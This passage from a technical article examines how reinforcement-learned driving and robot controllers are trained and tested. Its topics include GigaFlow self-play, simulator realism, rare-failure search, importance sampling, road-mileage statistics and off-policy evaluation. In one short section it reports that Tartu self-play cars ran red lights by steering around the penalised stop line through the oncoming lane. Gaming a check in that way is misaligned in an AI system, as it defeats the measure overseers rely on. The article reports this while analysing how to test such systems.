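Most of those transitions add little to training, because the critic can already predict what happens when a car drives straight along a quiet road. After collecting each batch, the program computes every transition's advantage and drops the transitions whose advantage is smaller than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest. This removes about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In a smaller experiment, a version without the filter also scored much lower on one set of CARLA routes. The program separately drops the experience of the blinded and randomly braking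 drivers, so that the policy doesn't learn from their mistakes.

PPO then makes three passes over the remaining fifth of the data and discards it too. The replay ratio, averaged over all the data collected, is about 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 64 for the original DDPG.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their filter a variant of prioritized experience replay, an off-policy technique, but the filter selects only from fresh data. Reusing old data would be harder to justify in self-play than for a single car. The lane keeper's old transitions stayed valid because the car's physics did not depend on which controller was steering. In self-play, the next state also depends on how the other drivers react, and in an old transition those drivers were following an older policy. A car trained on such data would partly learn to handle behavior that the other drivers no longer show.

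### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long test inside GigaFlow, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For reference, the paper gives one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

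The test conditions were gentler than those in training:

| Setting | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Collision coefficient $\alpha$ | 0 to 3, at random | 3 for everyone |
| Random disturbances to vehicle motion | yes | none |
| Traffic lights | random timing, some missing | CARLA's defaults |
| Vehicle size that drivers perceive | true size | 10 cm larger on each side |
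| Other road users visible | nearest 20 | up to nearest 40 |

These choices make sense for building a reliable traffic simulator, the stated purpose of this configuration, but they make the result a poor estimate of how often the policy would crash on a real road.

The policy was trained in the same simulator used to test it, so any error in the simulator's physics affects both training and testing. During development, the researchers repeatedly watched videos of crashes and fixed the coding errors behind some of them. This was necessary because at such low crash rates, a rare bug can cause most of the remaining incidents. But reviewing crashes only finds errors that cause them, so it would miss an error that makes driving too easy, such as tyres that never slip.

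The simulation also idealises perception. GigaFlow limits how many road users a driver can see but doesn't model one vehicle hiding another, so a cyclist behind a lorry can still be visible. *Pictura* (2026), a later self-play project, notes that on-board sensors can rarely supply the kind of information these policies act on. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrows this gap by training on simple rendered images, arguing that the images need not look realistic for a policy to learn robust driving.

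### When the other drivers are copies

Every driver in the long test was also a careful copy of the policy, so both drivers in a near miss would try to avoid a collision. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used PPO and self-play to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with randomised rewards like GigaFlow's. In 49 per cent of collisions late in training, one of the vehicles had a collision coefficient in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about a fifth of all pairs include such a driver. The other driver's coefficient made little difference. A careful policy can therefore have far more collisions among careless drivers than among copies of itself.

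Policies trained against copies of themselves can also settle on conventions that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of encounters. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome only once. This policy would score perfectly on a collision count, yet a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025), which keeps self-play policies close to a model of human driving, warns that policies trained only for reward may fail to coordinate safely with people.

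Some of the Tartu cars also ran red lights without incurring the penalty. The simulator penalised crossing the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16 per cent of the red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

Apple's GigaFlow policy may not share these faults. The Tartu networks were a tenth of its size, and the one in these tests trained on 57 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. On the same CARLA routes, the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while GigaFlow scored 92 to 99 and rarely ran a red light. However, testing GigaFlow among copies of itself could not have ruled these faults out.

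### Tests in other simulators

The Apple researchers' best answer to these objections is that the policy also works in simulators they did not build. They tested one trained policy on three outside benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Best earlier score | GigaFlow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | rule-based cars, scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
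| nuPlan | simulated cars, recorded pedestrians | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | simulated cars on recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios come from real driving and last 8 to 14 seconds. They include perception errors, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The results on these two benchmarks are good evidence that the policy doesn't depend on meeting copies of itself or on perfect data. The CARLA result is less independent, because GigaFlow's training maps are variants of CARLA's. The scores also depend on how each benchmark measures good driving. The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, and the researchers devised the combined Waymax score themselves.

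Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute most of the remaining incidents to the benchmarks. In CARLA, they put 33 per cent down to gridlock among CARLA's own cars, 20 per cent to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and 16 per cent to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios:

- nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, such as another road user inside the car
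- four involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving
- two happened because other vehicles ran red lights

Of 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, the paper classifies 104 as unavoidable because of the simulated cars' behaviour, 78 as already present when the scenario started, and the other five as avoidable and the policy's fault.

The developers judged their own policy, although they also released the videos. Even on their classification, zero at-fault collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.27 per cent on the at-fault collision rate per scenario. The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each and total 98 hours, so five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. Perception errors and odd behaviour by the simulated cars contributed to some of these. But 20 hours is so far from 17.5 years that neither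 figure can be used as a crash rate for real roads. The researchers say that claims about the physical world have to wait until someone transfers such policies out of simulation.

### Traffic that does not react

The four pedestrian collisions in nuPlan show a common problem with recorded traffic. The pedestrians followed their recorded paths and walked into a stopped car because the car was somewhere else in the original recording.

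Replaying recorded traffic can make a policy look worse or better than it is, because the recorded cars don't react to it. Suppose a human driver went through a junction at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind. If the tested policy stops before the junction instead, the recorded car will run into it, though a real driver would probably have braked. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human merge, that driver will also slow down for a policy that merges too aggressively. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls simply replaying recordings insufficient.

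nuPlan has a separate challenge for each of three levels of realism. An open-loop test compares the policy's proposed path with what the human driver did, and the car never follows the proposal. In a closed-loop test, the car does what the policy decides and the policy has to deal with the consequences, but the other traffic may still be a recording. In a reactive closed-loop test, the other vehicles respond too. GigaFlow took the reactive version, in which the cars follow the intelligent driver model:

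$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ a safety margin and $a$ the acceleration limit. With a limit of 1 m/s², a car at half its desired speed accelerates at about 0.7 m/s² if the gap is twice the safety margin. If the policy's car cuts in and leaves a gap of half the margin, the car behind brakes at about 3 m/s².

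The simulated car never gets distracted and doesn't wave anyone through. Reactive traffic models can also be wrong in more obvious ways, as when Waymax's cars swerved into the car under test. Accepting a closed-loop result means accepting the traffic model too, so an assessor needs evidence that the model's reactions resemble those of people.

### Refining a model of human driving

GigaFlow's policy learned to drive from scratch. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the company also trains its self-driving trucks with self-play. Companies more commonly train a model on human driving first, then refine it with RL. Imitation teaches the model ordinary driving skills efficiently, but small errors can take it into situations that its human examples never covered, where it makes larger ones. *OPTED* (2026) cites this as a reason for closed-loop training. It also calls RL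 "sample-inefficient", but in comparison with supervised learning, which needs far less interaction than either on-policy or off-policy RL.

*AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition run by the chip-maker Nvidia, gives an unusually complete account of the refinement. Its planner has 48.3 million parameters and learned by imitation to choose among 8,192 possible paths. The developers froze those parameters and used PPO to train about half a million extra ones, along with a separate critic. A penalty grows as the new policy's choices diverge from the original's, which keeps the car close to human driving while it learns from 1,761 reconstructed scenes. The refined planner can still drive through a red light because its original training labels left out the state of the traffic lights.

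NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports that the company's 32-billion-parameter driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, went through RL after its initial training. Other developers can refine their own models in a simulator with reactive traffic, using Nvidia's AlpaGym software. AlpaGym includes GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts instead of using a critic. A related competition measures how long a model drives in reconstructed scenes without an at-fault incident. This is more useful for assessing safety than average reward, but Nvidia's announcement reports no road tests of the new model.

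Momenta, a Chinese company, already supplies carmakers such as SAIC General Motors with driver-assistance systems trained partly by RL. Momenta (2025) says its R6 model is based on RL and more than 3 billion km of real driving data. Momenta (2026) lists three stages for the successor, R7: training on real data, closed-loop simulation, and RL inside a learned model of the world. The company says that R7 has entered mass production and that more than 800,000 vehicles use Momenta's systems. The R7 announcement offers demonstrations as evidence of safety but gives no reward function or failure rate. It also doesn't name the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the training was on-policy.

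### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo, which operates cars with no human driver, describes two training loops in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In the first, the driving model learns by RL in a simulator. In the second, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in records from the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. The company then tests the changes in simulation and releases a new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. In the car, a separate validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

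Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But by its 2025 account, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model represents a hazard wrongly, the simulator may fail to produce it, the driving model may fail to avoid it, and the Critic may fail to flag it. This makes checks that don't derive from the foundation model especially valuable, including road data, human reviewers and the physical limits in the validation layer.

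Waymo's road record is much stronger evidence than any of the simulated results. In 2025 the company reported more than 100 million miles without a human driver and a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. These results reflect the whole system, including its sensors, maps and validation layer, so RL's contribution can't be determined from them. They also cover many software versions, so the average could be good even if the newest version had a fault. Neither of Waymo's articles names the RL algorithm, gives the reward function or reports a failure rate from simulation.

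### Evidence that a simulator is realistic

Wayve now puts much of its published work into simulation. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates video of driving scenes from several cameras at once, including rare situations, for training and evaluation. Wayve designed its successor, GAIA-3, specifically for evaluation, according to James (2025) in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 can generate "what-if" versions of dangerous scenes, and that early internal tests suggest simulated performance now matches real driving more closely. These accounts don't establish what part RL plays in Wayve's current driving model, seven years after the Twizy experiment.

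An assessor needs to see a closer match between simulation and reality, but people outside a company can't check this from its internal tests. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, based on paired tests of how the same system drives in simulation and in reality. Axios found that other companies don't share similar measurements, though Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. A score like Waabi's is most informative about situations common enough to test in both settings, so a simulator could match ordinary driving almost perfectly and still get the physics of a skid wrong.

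## Finding failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes

Random tests can miss a rare failure even in a perfectly realistic simulator. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) measured how many random tests it took to make two well-trained simulated controllers fail, then found failures using a small fraction of that number.

### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

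One of the controllers had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each episode started from a different standing pose and lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the controller failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The researchers trained five of these controllers with D4PG, an off-policy descendant of DDPG. Each training run lasted about 275,000 episodes and took eight hours. They then tested the version from each run that looked most reliable, and the median one failed once in 110,000 episodes.

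To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester needs $n$ random episodes, where

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3.0 \times 110{,}000 \approx 330{,}000$$

That is more episodes than the humanoid needed for training, and testers usually run far fewer. After 10,000 episodes, a tester still has a 91 per cent chance of having seen no falls. The $3/n$ rule would then give an upper bound of one fall in 3,300 episodes, which is correct but 33 times the true rate.

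The other controller drove a car in TORCS, the racing game from the original DDPG experiments. Every episode used a new, randomly generated track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The researchers trained five of these controllers with an on-policy actor-critic method, for about 270,000 episodes each. The median controller crashed once in 1,000 episodes.

### Learning from weaker versions

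If testers knew which starting poses were dangerous, they could concentrate on those. A neural network could learn to recognise them from examples, but collecting even 100 falls from the finished humanoid would take about 11 million episodes.

Uesato and colleagues instead used falls from training, when earlier versions of the controller fell much more often. Their failure predictor takes a starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much exploration noise the program was adding to the actions, and returns the probability of a fall. They trained it on the last 200,000 episodes of the humanoid's training and the last 150,000 of the driver's, leaving out the early period when the controllers failed constantly.

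To search for a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs a single episode from it. It repeats this with fresh poses until the humanoid falls. For the driver, it chooses from 1,000 tracks at a time. Checking thousands of candidates takes little time because the predictor runs much faster than the simulator.

| Median cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
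|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours |
| Search with the predictor | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes | 33 episodes, 6 minutes |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The reductions are medians over five controllers, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded counts. If the predictor's training time is included, the search finds its first failure 27 times faster for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Drawing ten times as many candidates made the search about twice as efficient.

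Other search methods start from the finished controller. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes STARLA, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate episodes that are likely to end in an unsafe state. STARLA looks for unsafe behaviour instead of low reward because a car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and get a higher reward.

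A developer can use such failures to find and fix faults. But a search for the worst cases doesn't show how often the controller would fail in normal use.

### Turning hard tests into a failure rate

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly hard cases and still estimate the normal failure rate. Each result gets a weight that corrects for how much the tester over- or under-sampled that starting condition. If $p_X(x)$ is how often starting condition $x$ occurs naturally and $q(x)$ is how often the tester chooses it, the estimated failure rate after $n$ tests is

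$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\, C_t, \qquad W_t = \frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, because the $q$ terms cancel. With $f(x)$ for the probability of failure from $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}[W C] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x) = \sum_x p_X(x)\, f(x)$$

This requires the tester to try every condition that can lead to failure at least occasionally.

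Suppose that 1 per cent of starting poses are hard, that the humanoid falls from one hard pose in 1,000, and that it never falls from an easy one. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000. A tester runs 10,000 episodes, half of them from hard poses. Those 5,000 episodes produce about five falls, and each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. With 10,000 random episodes, the tester would probably have seen no falls.

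Suppose the humanoid also falls in one of every 100,000 episodes that start from an easy pose. Easy poses are so common that this doubles its overall failure rate. But the tester runs only 5,000 episodes from easy poses, so 95% of the time there will be no such fall and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining 5% of tests, a single fall with a weight of 1.98 will make the estimate about ten times too high. The method is still unbiased, but a tester who uses it once will probably underestimate the risk.

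A common safeguard is to draw some of the test conditions from their natural distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this to keep the weights bounded. If 10 per cent of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. But Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, warn that even an estimator with finite variance can be unstable when the number of tests is fixed. The humanoid example has this problem even though no weight exceeds 2.

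Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate when the outcome also depends on chance. If a fall is 100 times more likely from one pose than from another, the tester oversamples the riskier pose by a factor of ten. They measured how many episodes it took for 95 per cent of estimates to come within a factor of three of the true rate. This took 750 episodes for the driver, compared with 11,000 with random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000.

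These savings, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common type of failure. A factor of three is also a wide margin, since for the median humanoid it allows any estimate between one fall in 37,000 episodes and one in 330,000.

The approach is still used for legged robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to the Go2, a four-legged robot with a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, random testing would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

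### Choosing among 50 saved policies

A training run produces many versions of a policy, and developers often install the last one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at regular intervals during training. The failure rate did not decrease steadily. Late in training, the humanoid fell too rarely for those falls to influence learning much, so a later version could be less reliable than an earlier one.

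After random testing, 36 of the 50 versions had never fallen, so the tester would have had to choose among them at random. Tests guided by the predictor soon produced falls in the weaker versions. The version selected this way averaged more than three times as many episodes between falls as one chosen at random from those 36.

To check the choice, the researchers ran another 160,000 random episodes for each version. These 8 million episodes took 231 processor-days, and two versions still never fell.

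### When past failures are a poor guide

The predictor works if the finished controller fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed. It doesn't need the finished controller's failure rate. If earlier versions fell 1,000 times as often but from the same kinds of pose, the predictor can still rank the poses correctly, and the weights correct the estimated rate.

Suppose instead that early versions fell mainly when leaning backwards. The finished controller can handle that, but now falls when its feet are close together. The predictor would direct the tests towards poses that are no longer dangerous and away from the new weakness. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such cases. As a precaution, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures.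 This requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but both could still miss a new type of failure that is also very rare.

The researchers also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. For the median humanoid, this found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, 11 times faster than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle every pose from which it had fallen in training, so replaying those poses found no falls, although it still fell from others.

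Replay also found no failures for the drivers. They had trained on sharper turns than the tests used, so fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the tests, and none of those caused a crash. A developer should still repeat past failures to check that a fault is gone, but a clean result is only weak evidence that no other faults remain.

### Why the number of tests doesn't depend on training

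The humanoid learned off-policy and the driver on-policy, but the study can't show which kind of training produces more reliable controllers, because the tasks differed and the researchers reduced each controller's failures in a different way. Demonstrations from another trained policy cut the humanoid's failure rate about fourfold, while training on harder tracks cut the driver's about twentyfold.

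As with the $3/n$ rule, the number of random tests depends only on the frozen policy's failure rate, not on how the policy learned.

Efficient training does change the proportion of the total cost that goes to testing. Suppose that three methods each produce a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, and that the tester runs 330,000 episodes to look for a fall:

| Training episodes | Test episodes | Total | Testing's share |
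|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 330,000 | 3,330,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 330,000 | 630,000 | 52% |
| 30,000 | 330,000 | 360,000 | 92% |

The first tenfold saving in training cuts the total by about 80 per cent, and the second cuts what remains by only 43 per cent. On real hardware, testing can already take longer than training. HIL-SERL's robot arm learned to insert a memory card from 53 minutes of motion, but supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 would take about four hours of trials without a failure. The difficulty with off-policy methods is therefore that they can produce a controller from so little data that training gives the developer hardly any evidence about rare failures.

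This argument assumes that the methods produce equally reliable controllers. One method may well produce better controllers than another on a particular task, but a tester has to measure that. The argument also covers only random tests. Guided tests like those of Uesato and colleagues use training records, so how the controller learned can affect how well the tests work.

Off-policy training may have a small advantage here. The humanoid's training used simulators with different amounts of exploration noise, and an off-policy method can learn from all of them. The noisier simulators probably also produced more falls for training the predictor, though the researchers didn't test this separately. But a replay buffer isn't essential, because a developer can log episodes that the learning algorithm no longer uses. The driver's predictor used 150,000 episodes from on-policy training.

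### Hundreds of millions of miles

Cars on public roads would need an enormous number of random tests. In 2013, American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates that a developer would need 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving car's rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

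A clean record is the most favourable case. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Less serious outcomes happen more often and therefore need fewer miles:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
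| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is based on an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Detecting an improvement of only 5 per cent in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before putting their cars on the market.

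Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That exceeds every figure in the table for injuries and crashes but falls short of the 275 million miles for deaths. Those miles also span many versions of the software.

The RAND calculation gives a mile on an empty motorway the same weight as a mile among drivers who cut in and brake suddenly, although most of the information about crashes comes from encounters like these.

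### Training traffic to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses RL to train the traffic around the car under test, so that dangerous situations occur more often without distorting the estimated crash rate. Most of the time, the simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network.

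The weight of each test is the product of the ratios for all the manoeuvres in it. Suppose that human drivers would cut in at some moment with a probability of 0.001, and the trained traffic does so with a probability of 0.1. A crash after that cut-in gets a weight of 0.01. If a second such manoeuvre was also needed, the weight falls to 0.0001. A product of many such factors can vary wildly, so the traffic departs from normal behaviour only occasionally and the factor at every other step is 1. (Researchers also apply such weights to a controller's own recorded actions, to estimate how a different policy would perform.)

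Like the failure predictor, the traffic network is hard to train because almost nothing in ordinary driving shows how crashes happen. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every moment when a crash was not possible within a short time, such as one second, and joined up the rest. This is the "dense" part of the method. In a preliminary experiment that used PPO to make the car crash as often as possible, this editing removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. PPO learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, but learned nothing useful when it trained on all of them.

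Off-policy training was important for the full method. The reward favoured traffic that made the crash estimate more precise. When the researchers collected training data with the traffic policy that was still learning, the reward no longer matched that goal, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting all the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout training. The choice between on-policy and off-policy training therefore matters to a tester here, but for training the test traffic, not the car.

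The researchers counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

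On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one test in 310 with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic. On average, a crash with the trained traffic therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash with ordinary traffic.

In the test-track experiments, a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on an empty track while its computer received data on virtual vehicles. Michigan Engineering (2023) says the main benefit is that the car meets rare events more often, which makes testing much cheaper. The figures for ordinary traffic on the two tracks were calculated, because no developer could repeat the physical tests 25 million times.

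Feng and colleagues checked their estimate for the two-lane highway against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. At the measured crash rate, those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark has a margin of error of about 27 per cent. The two estimates agree within that margin, but a smaller bias could go undetected.

The result also depends on the model of human driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the weights for those crashes and their contribution to the estimated crash rate will be half what they should be. The study varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, roadworks or other conditions. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the track tests assessed the car's decisions better than its sensors' ability to detect real vehicles.

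### Deciding whether to install a controller

Two methods from 2026 turn test results into a decision. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents one for controllers in industrial plants. The operator first specifies the expected conditions, such as sensor noise and delays, and the highest acceptable failure probability (5 per cent in the experiments). The program then searches for the conditions where the controller starts to fail, concentrating on those likely in normal use.

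A neural network uses the results to predict the controller's overall failure probability. The program tests the network on 500 other controllers with known failure rates and calculates a safety margin from the network's errors. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. A controller with a predicted failure probability of 2 per cent passes, because 2 + 2 is below the limit of 5. A controller with a prediction of 7 per cent fails. If the prediction is 4 per cent, the program abstains and the plant keeps using a conventional controller.

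Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. On average, 4.4 per cent of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method, and it reached a definite decision in 88.6 per cent of cases. The search took 152 simulations per controller, while competing methods took 185 to 320. But the 152 doesn't include the simulations needed to measure the 500 comparison controllers. The paper gives 500 simulations per controller as enough for reliable labels, which would add another 250,000 in total.

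The guarantee applies on average, and it assumes that controllers come from the same kind of training as the comparison group. That assumption no longer holds if a developer trains 20 controllers with different seeds and submits only the best. The guarantee also depends on the expected conditions being right. When the simulated plant differed from the specification by 30 per cent, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4 per cent, or to 9.2 per cent if the operator kept recalibrating the program.

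*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a buyer receives a controller without any information about its training. The buyer can send it observations and see its actions, but can't inspect the network. CORE-RL runs 10,000 episodes in each test condition and counts an episode as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety limit. The controller passes if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 90 per cent confidence, is no more than 5 per cent.

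The combined definition of failure matters because a controller can do well on one part and badly on the other. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot completed its task in more than 98 per cent of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8 per cent. Only two of 12 controllers passed under ideal conditions, both trained with a version of TRPO that penalises safety violations. A third controller narrowly failed, with a measured failure rate of 4.6 per cent and an upper bound of 5.1 per cent.

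The researchers then added noise to the sensors and motors. One of the two successful controllers, which steers a simple robot to a goal, performed well despite motor noise, but moderate sensor noise raised its failure rate from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent. The buyer could use these results to define an operational design domain that requires accurate sensors.

Whether a controller passes also depends heavily on the safety limit. The developers trained the safety-aware controllers to keep their average safety cost below 25 per episode, but the main tests allowed up to 100. For the four-legged robot under small disturbances, tightening the test limit to 25 raised the average upper bound on the failure rate from about 3 to 80 per cent.

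All four training algorithms in the CORE-RL experiments were on-policy, and the researchers trained one controller per algorithm and task. The results therefore describe 12 particular controllers and can't be used to rank the algorithms. The test would work the same way for an off-policy controller, since it uses no information about training.

GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one, are enough to meet the 5 per cent threshold. They suggest starting with a few episodes and adding more if the early results look promising. But their confidence bounds assume that the buyer fixes the number of episodes in advance, so a buyer who adds episodes based on early results should use a sequential test instead.

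A 5 per cent threshold is about 5,500 times higher than the failure rate of the median DeepMind humanoid. Lowering the threshold to one failure in 110,000 episodes would require about 253,000 episodes without a failure at the same confidence level. Testing all nine combinations of sensor and motor noise that CORE-RL typically uses would require about 2.3 million.

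## Estimating a new policy's performance from old data

An off-policy method can finish training with a million stored transitions, but testing the finished controller may take hundreds of thousands of new episodes. Off-policy evaluation is meant to reduce that testing. It uses data collected by running one policy (the behaviour policy) to estimate how well another (the target policy) would perform.

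### What a replay buffer contains

The crash rate in a replay buffer reflects a mixture of controllers, none of which the developer will install. In the original DDPG experiments, the actor changed slightly after almost every step, so the million transitions in a full buffer came from about a million different policies, all with exploration noise. In HIL-SERL, the robot-arm system, some actions came from a human operator.

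The last batch of an on-policy run matches the final policy more closely, because the policy changes only once after the batch is collected. In Sabatini and colleagues' PPO set-up, that batch holds 66 minutes of robot time, or about 200 walks of 20 seconds. Even 200 complete walks without a fall would only bound the failure rate at 1.5 per cent, and the batch consists of half-second fragments rather than complete walks. The policy also chose its actions at random during collection, whereas the installed version may always take the most likely one.

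Both kinds of data are also flawed because the final policy learned from them. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the estimate can be biased if the target policy depends on the episodes used to evaluate it. A developer can avoid this by setting some episodes aside before training, but this leaves less data to learn from.

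### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used to correct for unusual starting conditions, can also correct for a different choice of actions. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and the states that follow them. Dividing the target policy's probability by the behaviour policy's cancels the starting state and the physics, which are the same for both. The weight of an episode with $H$ steps is therefore

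$$\rho_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $\beta$ the behaviour policy. The estimated value of the target policy is the weighted average of the recorded returns $R_i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\, R_i$$

This needs no simulator and is unbiased, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take.

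Multiplying the ratios can produce extreme weights over long episodes. If the target policy is only 1.1 times as likely to take each recorded action as the policy that collected the data, the weight after 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. One such episode counts as much as about 13,800 episodes with a weight of 1. With a ratio of 0.9 per step, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003.

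Most episodes contain a mixture of high and low ratios, but the loss of information can still be severe. Suppose that the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the target policy slightly prefers one of them. Dividing the number of episodes by the average squared weight gives a rough measure of how many ordinary test episodes they are worth:

| Target policy's preference | Worth of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps | Worth of 1,000 episodes of 400 steps |
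|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 per cent | 370 | 19 |
| 60 to 40 per cent | 20 | less than 1 |

In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), 500 recorded trajectories had an effective sample size of about 1.5. Step-wise importance sampling reduces this loss by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. Weighted importance sampling divides the estimate by the average weight, which adds some bias but usually makes it much less variable.

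The method also requires complete episodes and the probability of each recorded action. PPO stores these probabilities because its update uses them, but a standard DDPG buffer doesn't store them. An evaluator can train a network to estimate the missing probabilities, though this adds another source of error.

### Policies without randomness

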